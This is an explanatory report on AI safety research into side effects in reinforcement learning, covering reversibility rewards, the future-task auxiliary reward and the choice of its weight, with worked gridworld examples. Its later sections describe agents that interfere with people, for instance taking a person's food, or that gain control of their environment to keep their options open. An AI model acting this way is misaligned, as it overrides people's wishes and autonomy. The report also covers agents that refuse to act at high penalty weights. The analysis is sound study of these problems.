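# Avoiding Side Effects by Preserving the Ability to Do Future Tasks

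## Side effects and why forbidding irreversible actions is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. Designers normally reward the agent for achieving its goal but don't specify the many things it should not damage on the way. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed adding a second reward for leaving the environment in a state where other tasks are still possible. They offered this as an improvement on an older method, which rewarded the agent for being able to return to the starting point and whose flaws explain much of the new design.

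The usual example is an agent that breaks a vase because it stands on the direct path across a room. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed in May 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, counted this as a side effect because the agent could have reached the other side by walking around the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had earlier described a robot that must move a box across a room and is rewarded only for the box's position. That reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so an agent that maximises it will accept major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

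Subtracting some reward for breaking the vase protects only the vase. As Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to identify every possible disruption. In practice, designers add penalties one at a time as they observe bad behaviour, which is tedious and doesn't prevent effects that nobody foresaw. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) called the explicit listing of such constraints labour-intensive and brittle. More generally, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argued that any model of a complex real-world setting will be incomplete, whether a person writes it or a machine learns it. The difficulty is related to the frame problem in early AI research, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of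 Philosophy, in *The Frame Problem*, describes as the challenge of stating in logic what an action changes without also writing out everything it leaves alone.

Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons for seeking a general remedy for side effects. First, very different jobs have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average, because the present arrangement of a room may already reflect people's preferences. This is only a tendency, and the same paper notes that an effect everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented.

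Researchers still use the early test cases. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes a puzzle from the suite by Leike and colleagues in which the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. It also recasts the suite's safety concerns as office-like text tasks, such as a database migration.

### States, rewards and discounting

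A *state* describes the environment at one moment, including where the agent and the box are and whether the vase is intact. At each step the agent observes the state and takes an *action*, such as moving one square to the left, and the environment changes to a new state. An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result, and stochastic if the result depends partly on chance. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the reward function $r$ determines its value in each state.

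An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It begins in a starting state $s_0$ and ends in a *terminal state*, for instance when the agent reaches the far side of the room. Leike and colleagues' test environments are gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves from square to square. An episode there lasts at most 100 steps, and the program then restores the board to its starting layout. This reset is convenient for training, but it also undoes any damage, so a vase that the agent broke in one episode is whole again at the start of the next.

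The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 received after $n$ steps is worth $\gamma^n$ now. Krakovna and colleagues also interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. The two interpretations agree because a task that continues with probability $\gamma$ at every step has probability $\gamma^n$ of still running after $n$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no terminal state, the task would last 100 steps on average.

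A *value function* gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy. The optimal value function, written $V^*$, assumes the best possible policy. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side of the room, and that the path through the vase takes four steps while the path around it takes six. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first path has a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ and the second $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$, so the best policy breaks the vase. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are closer, at 0.961 and 0.941, but the best policy still breaks the vase, as it does for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

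An *auxiliary reward* is a reward that the designer adds to the task reward to shape how the agent does the task. The agent then maximises $r(s) + r_{\text{aux}}(s)$, where a weight $\beta$ inside $r_{\text{aux}}$ sets how much the auxiliary reward counts. A general remedy for side effects would be a single formula for $r_{\text{aux}}$ that protects the vase, the socket and the things nobody thought to mention.

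### The reversibility reward

One candidate rule is to forbid actions the agent cannot undo, such as breaking the vase. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) had already used the ability to return as a criterion of safety for agents that learn by exploring, such as a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. It calls a policy safe at level $\delta$ if, when the experimenter recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy brings it back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. The definition does not require certainty because most environments contain some small chance of an accident that breaks the system. Checking whether safe policies exist is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all large cases. The paper's algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute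 but excludes some safe policies.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that earns reward for returning the environment to its starting state. Before the forward policy's chosen action takes effect, the program estimates how much reward the reset policy would earn after it. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. When a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed.

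On a small grid with some squares that the agent could not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut outside resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task for a robot, the method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many outside resets.

Both papers are about safe exploration, that is, about harm during learning. The side effects problem persists after learning has finished: a perfectly trained agent breaks the vase because its reward favours the shorter path. The idea carries over, though, if the ability to return becomes part of the reward, and Leike and colleagues suggested a "reversibility regularizer" of this kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a measure that makes it exact. The reachability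 of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. (The 2018 paper allows this discount factor to differ from the one for the task.) Setting $y$ to the starting state gives the reversibility reward, $R(s;s_0)$ times the weight $\beta$. The measure equals 1 in the starting state, falls as the way back grows longer, and is 0 where no way back exists. It is also the value of a task whose only goal is to return to the start, which makes the reversibility reward a special case of the reward that the 2020 paper puts in its place.

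The reversibility reward is enough to protect the vase, even though it doesn't mention the vase. For simplicity, suppose the agent collects this reward only once, on arrival, and that $\beta = 1$. An agent that has broken the vase can never restore the starting state, so its total stays at 0.656. An agent that walked around the vase can return by the same route in six steps. This adds $0.9^6 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.282$ to its task value of 0.531, for a total of 0.814, so the agent prefers the longer path. Any $\beta$ above about 0.44 gives the same result.

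### The omelette

The 2018 paper also gives the example of an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Unlike crossing the room, which the agent can do without breaking the vase, making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would therefore forbid the omelette, however high the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues avoided such cases by assuming that the agent can return to the start from at least one state where it has earned full task reward. This assumption is mild for a robot practising a movement, but it fails for the omelette because every state with a finished omelette also has broken eggs.

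Turning the rule into a reward solves this first difficulty, because a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the loss of the reversibility reward. But once the first egg is cracked, $R(s;s_0)$ is 0 and stays there whatever the agent does next. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire therefore receive the same auxiliary reward, as the 2020 paper points out.

Suppose a careful agent needs ten steps to make the omelette, while a careless one needs eight but burns down the kitchen. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and again counting the auxiliary reward on completion, the careful policy has value $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ and the careless one $0.9^8 \approx 0.430$. The auxiliary term is $\beta \times 0$ in both cases, so the careless policy has the higher value for every $\beta$, and the designer cannot fix this by giving reversibility more weight.

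The 2018 paper describes the same defect with the sign reversed. If the agent receives a penalty of $1 - R(s;s_0)$, any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Discounting makes the penalty vary, but only among effects that the agent can undo. Knocking over a chair that takes two steps to set upright brings a smaller penalty than scattering papers that take twenty steps to gather.

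A designer would have to list everything that should stay the same in order to specify a better state to return to, such as a kitchen in which the omelette is ready and everything else is as it was. The auxiliary reward was supposed to make that list unnecessary.

Any task that uses something up poses the same problem as the omelette, and so do some tasks that only move things. In the 2020 paper's gridworlds, where the agent had to push a box out of its way or collect coins that then disappeared, the reversibility reward prevented no more side effects than having no auxiliary reward. Krakovna granted on AXRP that the box result could be called an artefact of a toy environment, but she thought it still illustrated something important, that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom of movement, while a box in a corner has lost all of it.

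The reversibility reward also depends on how finely states are described. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, observed that no agent could return to an earlier state if that meant putting every air molecule back in its old position. The reward would then be 0 after any action, so the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

### Why side effects matter

The 2020 paper argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same environment. For example, if the agent breaks a vase while crossing a room, it cannot put flowers in that vase when someone later asks for them for a dinner party.

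Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a sequence of two tasks. The first is the current task, which rewards the agent through $r$, and the second is an unknown future task with a different reward function. The environment does not reset between them, so the future task starts from the state in which the current task ended. Damage that a reset would have erased at the end of an ordinary training episode now reduces the reward the agent can earn later.

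Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire are both irreversible, but the broken egg rules out only the later tasks that needed that egg, while the fire rules out nearly everything anyone might want to do in the kitchen. An auxiliary reward based on which future tasks are still possible can therefore be lower for the fire than for the egg, even after the agent can no longer return to its starting state.

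The designer also has to define a range of possible future tasks instead of defining side effects. The paper describes this as the simpler problem, though how much simpler is debatable, since someone still has to decide which tasks to include.

The answer also implies that a side effect is bad only because it obstructs later tasks. Krakovna accepted this in the interview. If the agent only had to get to the other side of the room and no other task would ever follow, breaking the vase would not matter.

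## The reward for being able to do future tasks

To turn this idea into a reward, Krakovna and colleagues score each state by how well an agent starting there could do a range of possible future tasks. The auxiliary reward in state $s$ is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s).$$

Each $i$ is a possible future task, $F(i)$ is its probability, and $V_i^*(s)$ is its optimal value from state $s$. The sum is therefore the average value of the future tasks from $s$. As before, $\beta$ is the weight of the auxiliary reward. The factor $D(s)$ depends on whether the current task has ended.

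### The value of one future task

In each future task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state $g_i$ and 0 in every other state. In the paper, every state in the environment is equally likely to be the goal, so task $i$ has probability $F(i) = 1/|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. This is a simplification, and a designer could weight the tasks differently.

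The *goal distance* $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy for task $i$ takes to get from $s$ to $g_i$. With discounting, the value of the task is

$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance events. This is the reachability $R(s;g_i)$ of the 2018 paper under another name, so the future-task reward is built from the average reachability of all states.

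In a stochastic environment, $N_i(s)$ is a random number. The probability that it equals $n$ is the total probability of all $n$-step routes to the goal. The formula discounts each possible distance before averaging, and the order matters. Suppose a door on the way to the goal opens half the time, which puts the goal two steps away, and otherwise stays shut forever. The average distance is infinite, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the task has a value of $0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.405$.

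Discounting also discourages damage that the agent could repair. Filan asked on AXRP whether an agent that can mend a broken vase can still reach states where the vase is intact. Krakovna answered that it can, but that those states are further away than if the agent had walked around the vase. If mending takes ten steps and the discount factor is 0.9, a future task that needs the vase keeps only $0.9^{10} \approx 35$ per cent of its value.

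The paper defends using only rewards of 1 and 0 to represent what people will want later on the grounds that more complex tasks can often be broken down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has left two vases intact can also do a task that involves both. If every state is equally likely to be the goal of a future task, a room with flowers in both vases is also a possible goal. The current task can have any reward function, since the restriction applies only to future tasks.

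### A room with three states

An example invented for this report shows the size of these quantities. In the starting state $S$, the agent has not yet done its task and the vase is intact. In $I$, the task is done and the vase is intact, and in $B$, the task is done and the vase is broken. From $S$ or $I$, the agent can stay where it is or move to either of the other two states in one step. Once in $B$, it can only stay there. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the three goals equally likely, the values are as follows.

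| Present state | Goal $S$ | Goal $I$ | Goal $B$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.933 |
| $I$ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.933 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

Breaking the vase lowers the average by 0.6, but not to 0, because one possible future task is to have a broken vase in the room.

### Why the reward depends on whether the task has ended

The factor $D(s)$ is the probability that the future task starts now, in state $s$, given that the current task has lasted until now. If $s$ is a terminal state of the current task, that task has ended, so $D(s) = 1$. Interpreting $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues gives $D(s) = 1-\gamma$ in every other state. When the current task stops, the future task starts from the state the agent is in.

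Write $\bar V(s)$ for the average in the last column of the table. An agent that finishes its task after $n$ steps, having passed through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, collects a total auxiliary reward of

$$\beta\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{T=0}^{n-1}\gamma^T\, \bar V(s_T) + \gamma^n\, \bar V(s_n)\right].$$

The coefficients of the $\bar V$ terms add up to 1, so the total is $\beta$ times a weighted average of $\bar V$ over the states the agent visited. Each state's weight is the probability that the current task ends there. The total can't exceed $\beta$, however long the agent takes.

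Suppose that finishing in $I$ pays 0.9 and finishing in $B$ pays 1, because the route through the vase is more convenient. The agent has three options worth comparing, and their total discounted values at the start are

- $0.81 + 0.933\beta$ for going to $I$,
- $0.90 + 0.393\beta$ for going to $B$,
- $0.933\beta$ for staying in $S$ for ever.

Going to $I$ is better than going to $B$ when $0.54\beta > 0.09$, that is, when $\beta > 1/6$. For every $\beta$, however high, going to $I$ is also better than staying in $S$, because the agent gives up no future value by finishing the task in $I$.

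Without the factor $D$, the agent would receive the full $\beta\bar V(s)$ at every step, which would reward waiting. Staying in $S$ would be worth $0.933\beta/(1-0.9) = 9.33\beta$, compared with $0.81 + 1.77\beta$ for going to $I$ and $0.90 + 1.23\beta$ for going to $B$. The agent would break the vase if $\beta$ were below $1/9$ and do nothing if it were above, so no value of $\beta$ would make it finish the task without breaking the vase.

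Giving the auxiliary reward only in terminal states would cause the opposite problem. The agent would get nothing for keeping future tasks possible unless it finished, so it would have a reason to finish even when doing so causes great damage.

### Estimating the reward by simulation

Computing the average exactly requires the value of every state for every goal. The paper's Algorithm 1 instead estimates the average while the agent works on the current task. At time step $T$, with the environment in state $s_T$, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

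1. It draws a future task $i$ at random according to $F$.
2. It simulates an agent that starts in $s_T$ and follows the best policy for task $i$. If the simulated agent reaches $g_i$ within a time limit, the program records the discounted reward, and otherwise it records 0.
3. It repeats the draw and the simulation a fixed number of times, averages the results and multiplies the average by $\beta D(s_T)$.
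4. It adds this auxiliary reward to the task reward $r(s_T)$. If $s_T$ is terminal the episode ends, and if not, the agent takes its next real action.

Only the action in the last step changes the real environment. Krakovna said on AXRP that nobody deploys the agent on the future task. In the three-state room, the simulations from $B$ would return 1 whenever the program drew $B$ as the goal and 0 otherwise. With ten draws, the estimate would typically differ from the true average of 0.333 by about 0.15, which is usually small enough to tell $B$ from $I$.

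The printed algorithm is slightly inconsistent with the formula for $V_i^*$. It discounts the simulated reward by $\gamma^t$, with $t$ counted from the start of the episode, but the formula requires $\gamma^{t-T}$, which counts from the start of the future task. With the printed exponent, a future task would be worth less the longer the current task had been running, and the agent's ordinary discounting of later rewards would then reduce its value a second time.

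The simulations also assume that the program already has the best policy for every goal. An anonymous reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS found this highly restrictive, and asked why anyone who had such policies would still worry about how to specify rewards. The question conflates finding a policy with specifying a reward. "Reach this state" is a clear reward function, and a program can find a good policy for it through learning or computation. Designers struggle to write a reward function that covers everything they don't want, and a program's ability to reach any given state doesn't determine which states it should avoid. The method also needs only the values $V_i^*(s)$, which a program can learn approximately without running every policy.

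However, learning these values takes time, and the auxiliary reward is unreliable until the agent has learned them. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that the method is not ready to prevent side effects when an agent first acts in the real world. Values learned in a training environment may be wrong elsewhere, and an agent that learns them in the real world may cause damage before it has finished learning. They ran no experiments, but their argument follows directly from how the algorithm works, because an agent that doesn't yet know that broken vases stay broken will see no loss in breaking one.

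### Returning to the start as one task among many

The reversibility reward is the special case in which returning to the start is the only future task, so that $g_1 = s_0$ and $F(1) = 1$. The agent can still forgo this reward if the task reward is large enough. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues is stricter, because once the program blocks an action, the agent cannot take it, however large the task reward.

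In the three-state room, the reversibility reward also protects the vase. This reward is proportional to 1 in $S$, 0.9 in $I$ and 0 in $B$, and the agent goes to $I$ once $\beta$ exceeds $1/9$. The threshold is lower than the $1/6$ needed when averaging over three goals, because the reward now depends only on the task of returning to $S$, which is impossible once the vase is broken.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the starting state is always among the possible goals when every state has an equal chance, and conclude that their method penalises every side effect that the reversibility reward penalises. This is correct, but the penalties can differ greatly in size. Returning to the start has a weight of one third in a room with three states and one ten-thousandth in an environment with ten thousand. In the larger environment, the agent would receive almost no penalty for a side effect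 that only prevented this return. In practice, breaking something usually rules out many goals, and all of them contribute to the penalty.

### The egg that someone might need later

The same NeurIPS reviewer raised a more practical difficulty. It seems an agent that might need its eggs for a cake later would never use them for breakfast. Someone might always need a limited resource, so the agent would end up in "analysis paralysis", doing nothing in case an action prevented it from doing something else.

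A change to the three-state example shows when this happens. Let $S$ and $I$ now be two states of a kitchen with a whole egg, and let $B$ be the state in which the agent has made the egg into an omelette. Only reaching $B$ finishes the task, and it still gives a reward of 1. Cooking is worth $0.90 + 0.393\beta$, as before, and leaving the egg alone is worth $0.933\beta$. The agent refuses to cook when $0.54\beta > 0.90$, which means $\beta$ is above about 1.67.

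The reviewer is therefore right about high weights, but "never" is too strong. At $\beta = 1$ the agent cooks the omelette, even though this rules out two of the three possible future tasks. The auxiliary reward averages over future tasks and doesn't guarantee that each stays possible, so a possible cake task counts in proportion to its probability and doesn't by itself stop the agent from cooking.

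Krakovna and colleagues replied that $\beta$ has to be low enough for the agent to succeed at the current task. They choose the highest value that still allows this, and in their experiments they searched for it by trying a series of values. This answers the objection for any single task with a large enough reward, but it makes choosing $\beta$ difficult. A household robot that used the same $\beta$ for crossing the room with the vase and making the omelette would need a value between $1/6$ and about 1.67 to do both.

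### Choosing the weight

The average value of the future tasks always lies between 0 and 1, so $\beta$ is the amount of task reward that the agent would give up, at the end of its task, to keep all future tasks at full value rather than lose them all. A designer who doubles every task reward must also double $\beta$ to get the same behaviour. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such a weight may have to convert between units as well as express how much the designer cares about side effects.

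They also interpret the weight as a Lagrange multiplier, which in optimisation measures how much the best achievable result changes as a constraint is tightened. Instead of adding a weighted term, the designer could have the agent maximise task reward subject to a minimum future value. In the room with the vase, requiring the agent to finish in a state with an average future value of at least 0.5 gives the same choice as any $\beta$ above $1/6$. A designer may find the constraint easier to state, but still has to choose the minimum.

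Filan asked Krakovna on AXRP how to set the weight for a new task that one can't necessarily simulate. By default, she would start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent starts to act. With luck, the agent first does something useful while avoiding side effects, and ignores them only at much lower weights. She called this procedure ad hoc and not very satisfying. It works only if a broad range of suitable weights exists and the search doesn't skip over it. The gridworld with the box had such a range, but she did not know whether more complex environments would. In practice, she expected designers to tune the weight in simulations similar enough to the agent's intended environment.

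How broad the range is depends on how much the task itself uses up. Another invented kitchen has ten fragile things in it, including the eggs. Each is either whole or broken, nobody can mend any of them, and every combination is equally likely to be the goal of the future task. Leaving out the discounting of future tasks keeps the arithmetic simple. Once $k$ things are broken, the agent can reach only the combinations in which those $k$ things are broken, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the total. The first breakage therefore removes half of the original future value, the second a quarter, and so on.

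A careful agent breaks only the $k$ eggs that the omelette needs and earns 0.9. A careless agent earns 1 but burns down the kitchen and destroys all ten things, which leaves a future value of about 0.001. Both agents take the same time and break things at the last step. The agent cooks carefully if $\beta$ is high enough that the extra 0.1 doesn't justify burning down the kitchen, and low enough that the omelette still justifies breaking the eggs.

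| Eggs needed | Future value after careful cooking | Weights at which the agent cooks carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.20 to 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.40 to 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.81 to 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.063 | none |

The first three rows show the improvement over the reversibility reward, which could not prevent the fire at any weight. But the range of $\beta$ that works shrinks quickly. After three eggs, so little future value is left that protecting it requires a high $\beta$, and at nearly the same $\beta$ the agent does not cook at all.

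With three eggs, a search can easily miss the range of useful weights. A designer who starts at $\beta = 100$ and halves the weight each time will reach 1.56, where the agent still does nothing, and then 0.78, where it burns down the kitchen. Lindner and colleagues warn that a search with any fixed step size may jump from a weight that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier observation that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely.

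Smaller steps don't help with four eggs, because no weight makes the agent complete its task safely. As the designer lowers $\beta$, the agent does nothing until the weight is just above 1, and then it sets the kitchen on fire. Under the rule of choosing the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task, this would count as success, because the rule depends on the task reward and not on the damage. Someone therefore has to watch what the agent does at each weight, preferably in a simulation. The exact numbers depend on treating all combinations as equally likely goals, and a different $F$ would give different ranges.

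Starting high is still more cautious. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing, which is harmless in a kitchen, whereas a search that started low would let the agent cause damage first. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of methods for limiting an agent's effects, describes the same two failures, an agent that does nothing and one that has an unintended high impact. It concludes that using a penalty as a satisfactory constraint is an open problem, even if the penalty measures impact correctly.

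Changing the weight on a penalty can't fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It can use a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste or one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. If the penalty has a high weight, the system leaves the plant idle. At lower weights, it may choose the toxic reaction because that produces less waste. The future-task reward has the same weakness when a harmless change rules out as many goals as a harmful one.

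Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein avoid the weighted sum by putting the assigned task first and reducing side effects within a *slack*, an allowed loss of task performance. In the three-state example, a slack of 0.1 is enough for the agent to spare the vase, which lowers its task reward by 0.09. If sparing the vase lowered the reward by more than the slack, the agent would break it. With the same slack of 0.1, the agent still makes the omelette, because refusing would lose the whole task reward. The designer still has to choose the slack, but can do so by deciding how much worse the task may go, without knowing how the future tasks are scored.

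*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses this order. It first constrains harm to the people in the agent's care, then lets the agent pursue its own objective only among the actions that satisfy the constraint, although it also states conditions under which a penalty is sufficient. A strict constraint on the agent's own future tasks would bring back the problem with the egg. For example, a rule that the average in the three-state kitchen must stay above 0.5 would forbid the omelette, however large the reward for breakfast.

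## The incentive to interfere

In the examples so far, nothing in the environment changed unless the agent changed it. Real environments also contain other people and natural processes, where the future-task reward has a flaw. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a person eating food. Once the food is gone, the agent can't do any future task that involves it, so the average value of the future tasks falls. The agent gets a higher auxiliary reward if it prevents this loss by taking the food away from the person.

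The reward depends only on the state. If the food is gone, the agent loses the same amount whether the person ate it or the agent threw it away. The agent's incentive not to destroy something is therefore also an incentive to stop other people from using it up. Krakovna gave a second example on AXRP, in which the agent stops a person who is about to break a vase.

The reversibility reward has the same flaw. Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018 that it gives an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including those caused by other agents or the forces of nature. On AXRP, Krakovna called this a common issue with simpler measures, including empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its environment.

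Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had just joined DeepMind himself, summarised the 2020 paper in his *Alignment Newsletter* in terms of option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. The agent interferes with whatever is about to restrict its own options. Its calculation does not include the person's wish to eat, even though the reason for preserving future tasks was that people might want them done.

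Most people would welcome some interference, such as a robot catching a vase that the wind had knocked over. But the auxiliary reward doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted a change, so the agent has the same kind of reason to save the vase as to take someone's lunch before they eat it.

### Control of the environment

People use things up all the time, by eating, burning fuel or throwing away old furniture. In the earlier kitchen with ten fragile things, a cook who cracked one egg would halve the agent's future value. An agent could step in each time someone was about to use something up, but a more capable one might do better by making it impossible for people to use things up at all.

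In a note that Filan read out on AXRP, Krakovna warned that unless researchers eliminate the interference incentive, the agent may have a reason to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options. She described this as "not great for human autonomy".

The strength of this argument about incentives depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only move around a small board may be able to take a dish away, but it can't take over the restaurant. Gaining control might also delay the current task, which would reduce the incentive to seek it. However, a designer who raises $\beta$ to protect the vase increases the benefit of control in the same proportion.

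The incentive also makes it riskier to search for $\beta$ by starting with a high value. An agent with too high a $\beta$ usually does nothing in a room where nothing else moves, but it takes the food in a room with a hungry person. The first trial, which was meant to be the safest, then gives the agent the strongest reason to interfere.

### A formal definition

The 2018 paper described interference only informally, using a small conveyor-belt restaurant as its test case. Krakovna said on AXRP that some researchers who used this test interpreted it differently than she had intended, and that it took her longer to find a relatively formal definition.

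Krakovna and colleagues (2020) define interference relative to a *baseline policy* $\pi'$, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They assume that the agent should depart from this policy only to complete its current task, so interference is a departure for any other purpose. To test whether an auxiliary reward encourages interference, they remove the current task and check whether the agent still has a reason to depart from the baseline.

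They first define the *no-reward MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It consists of the states $\mathcal{S}$, the actions $\mathcal{A}$, the reward function $r$, the probabilities $p$ of moving from one state to another, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the starting state $s_0$. The no-reward version is

$$\mu_0 = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, r_0, p, \gamma, s_0), \qquad r_0(s) = 0 \text{ for every } s.$$

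Everything except the task reward stays the same, so the agent now receives only the auxiliary reward. The *no-reward value* of a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted auxiliary reward that an agent following it can expect:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{aux}}(s_0) + \gamma\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_1) + \gamma^2\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_2) + \cdots\right],$$

where $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the states the agent reaches after the start.

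There is an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the baseline from the start:

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

When an agent has no task, no policy should earn it more reward than following the baseline. Without an auxiliary reward, such an agent always meets this condition, because $W$ is then 0 for every policy. The interference incentive therefore comes from the auxiliary reward, which is meant to prevent side effects.

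For the future-task reward, $\beta$ multiplies $W$ equally for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest value. Lowering $\beta$ can't remove the incentive to interfere unless the designer sets it to 0.

### An example with two states

The paper's first example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The agent starts in $x_0$. Action $a$ takes it to $x_1$, where it stays whatever it does next, while action $b$ keeps it in $x_0$. The baseline policy always chooses $a$. In the food example, the food is on the plate in $x_0$, and the person has eaten it in $x_1$. Action $a$ lets the person eat, and action $b$ keeps the food away from them for another step.

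There are two possible future tasks, reaching $x_0$ and reaching $x_1$, with probabilities $F(0)$ and $F(1)$. Each state has a value of 1 for the task of reaching it. The agent can move from $x_0$ to $x_1$ in one step, so $x_0$ has a value of $\gamma$ for the task of reaching $x_1$. It can never get from $x_1$ to $x_0$, so $x_1$ has a value of 0 for the task of reaching $x_0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal probabilities, this gives the following values.

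| Present state | Goal $x_0$ | Goal $x_1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Neither state is terminal, so the factor $D$ in the auxiliary reward is always $1-\gamma$. Both policies start in $x_0$ and collect the same first reward, $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$. An agent that follows the baseline then spends every later step in $x_1$, where it receives $(1-\gamma)\beta F(1)$ each time. The discounts on these later steps add up to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1-\gamma$ cancels:

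$$W_{\pi'}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta F(1).$$

An agent that always chooses $b$ stays in $x_0$, where the average value of the future tasks is $F(0) + \gamma F(1)$. The same calculation gives

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\left[F(0) + \gamma F(1)\right].$$

The second value is larger when $F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1)$, which is the same as

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1).$$

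With the numbers in the table, the terms after the shared first reward are $0.855\beta$ for staying and $0.45\beta$ for following the baseline, so keeping the food away is worth nearly twice as much as letting the person eat.

The two sides of the condition correspond to what the agent loses under each policy. If it lets the change happen, it loses the whole value of reaching $x_0$. If it prevents the change, it can still reach $x_1$ later, and the one-step delay reduces that task's value by only a fraction $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent interferes unless the future task is at least ten times as likely to be reaching $x_1$ as reaching $x_0$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it interferes unless reaching $x_1$ is at least a hundred times as likely.

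If every state is equally likely to be the goal, as the paper assumes elsewhere, the condition becomes $1 > 1-\gamma$ and holds for every discount factor. It also holds for the reversibility reward, which corresponds to $F(0) = 1$ and $F(1) = 0$.

### How the definition depends on the baseline

The paper takes the baseline as given, but changing the baseline can change whether a behaviour counts as interference, even when the environment and auxiliary reward stay the same. Suppose the agent controls a freezer, $x_0$ is the state in which the food is frozen, and $x_1$ is the state in which it has spoiled. Keeping the freezer running is interference if the baseline is for the agent to be switched off, but not if the baseline is to keep the freezer running.

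The definition also covers harmless actions taken when nobody else is present. For example, an agent might start at one end of an empty corridor three squares long, where each square is equally likely to be its next goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average value of the future tasks is 0.903 at the end of the corridor and 0.933 in the middle. The agent collects a total of $0.903\beta$ if it stays where it is and $0.930\beta$ if it steps to the middle and waits there, so the basic reward creates an interference incentive.

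This counts as interference because Krakovna said she wanted an agent without a task to do nothing, though the word may seem excessive. The definition doesn't try to separate harmful departures from harmless ones, and doing so would require some of the information about people's preferences that the method was meant to avoid needing.

### Adding the task back

Filan raised a more serious objection on AXRP. The definition determines which policy must be best when there is no task, but it doesn't rank the other policies. That ranking matters once the agent has a task, because the best policy overall may then be one of the others.

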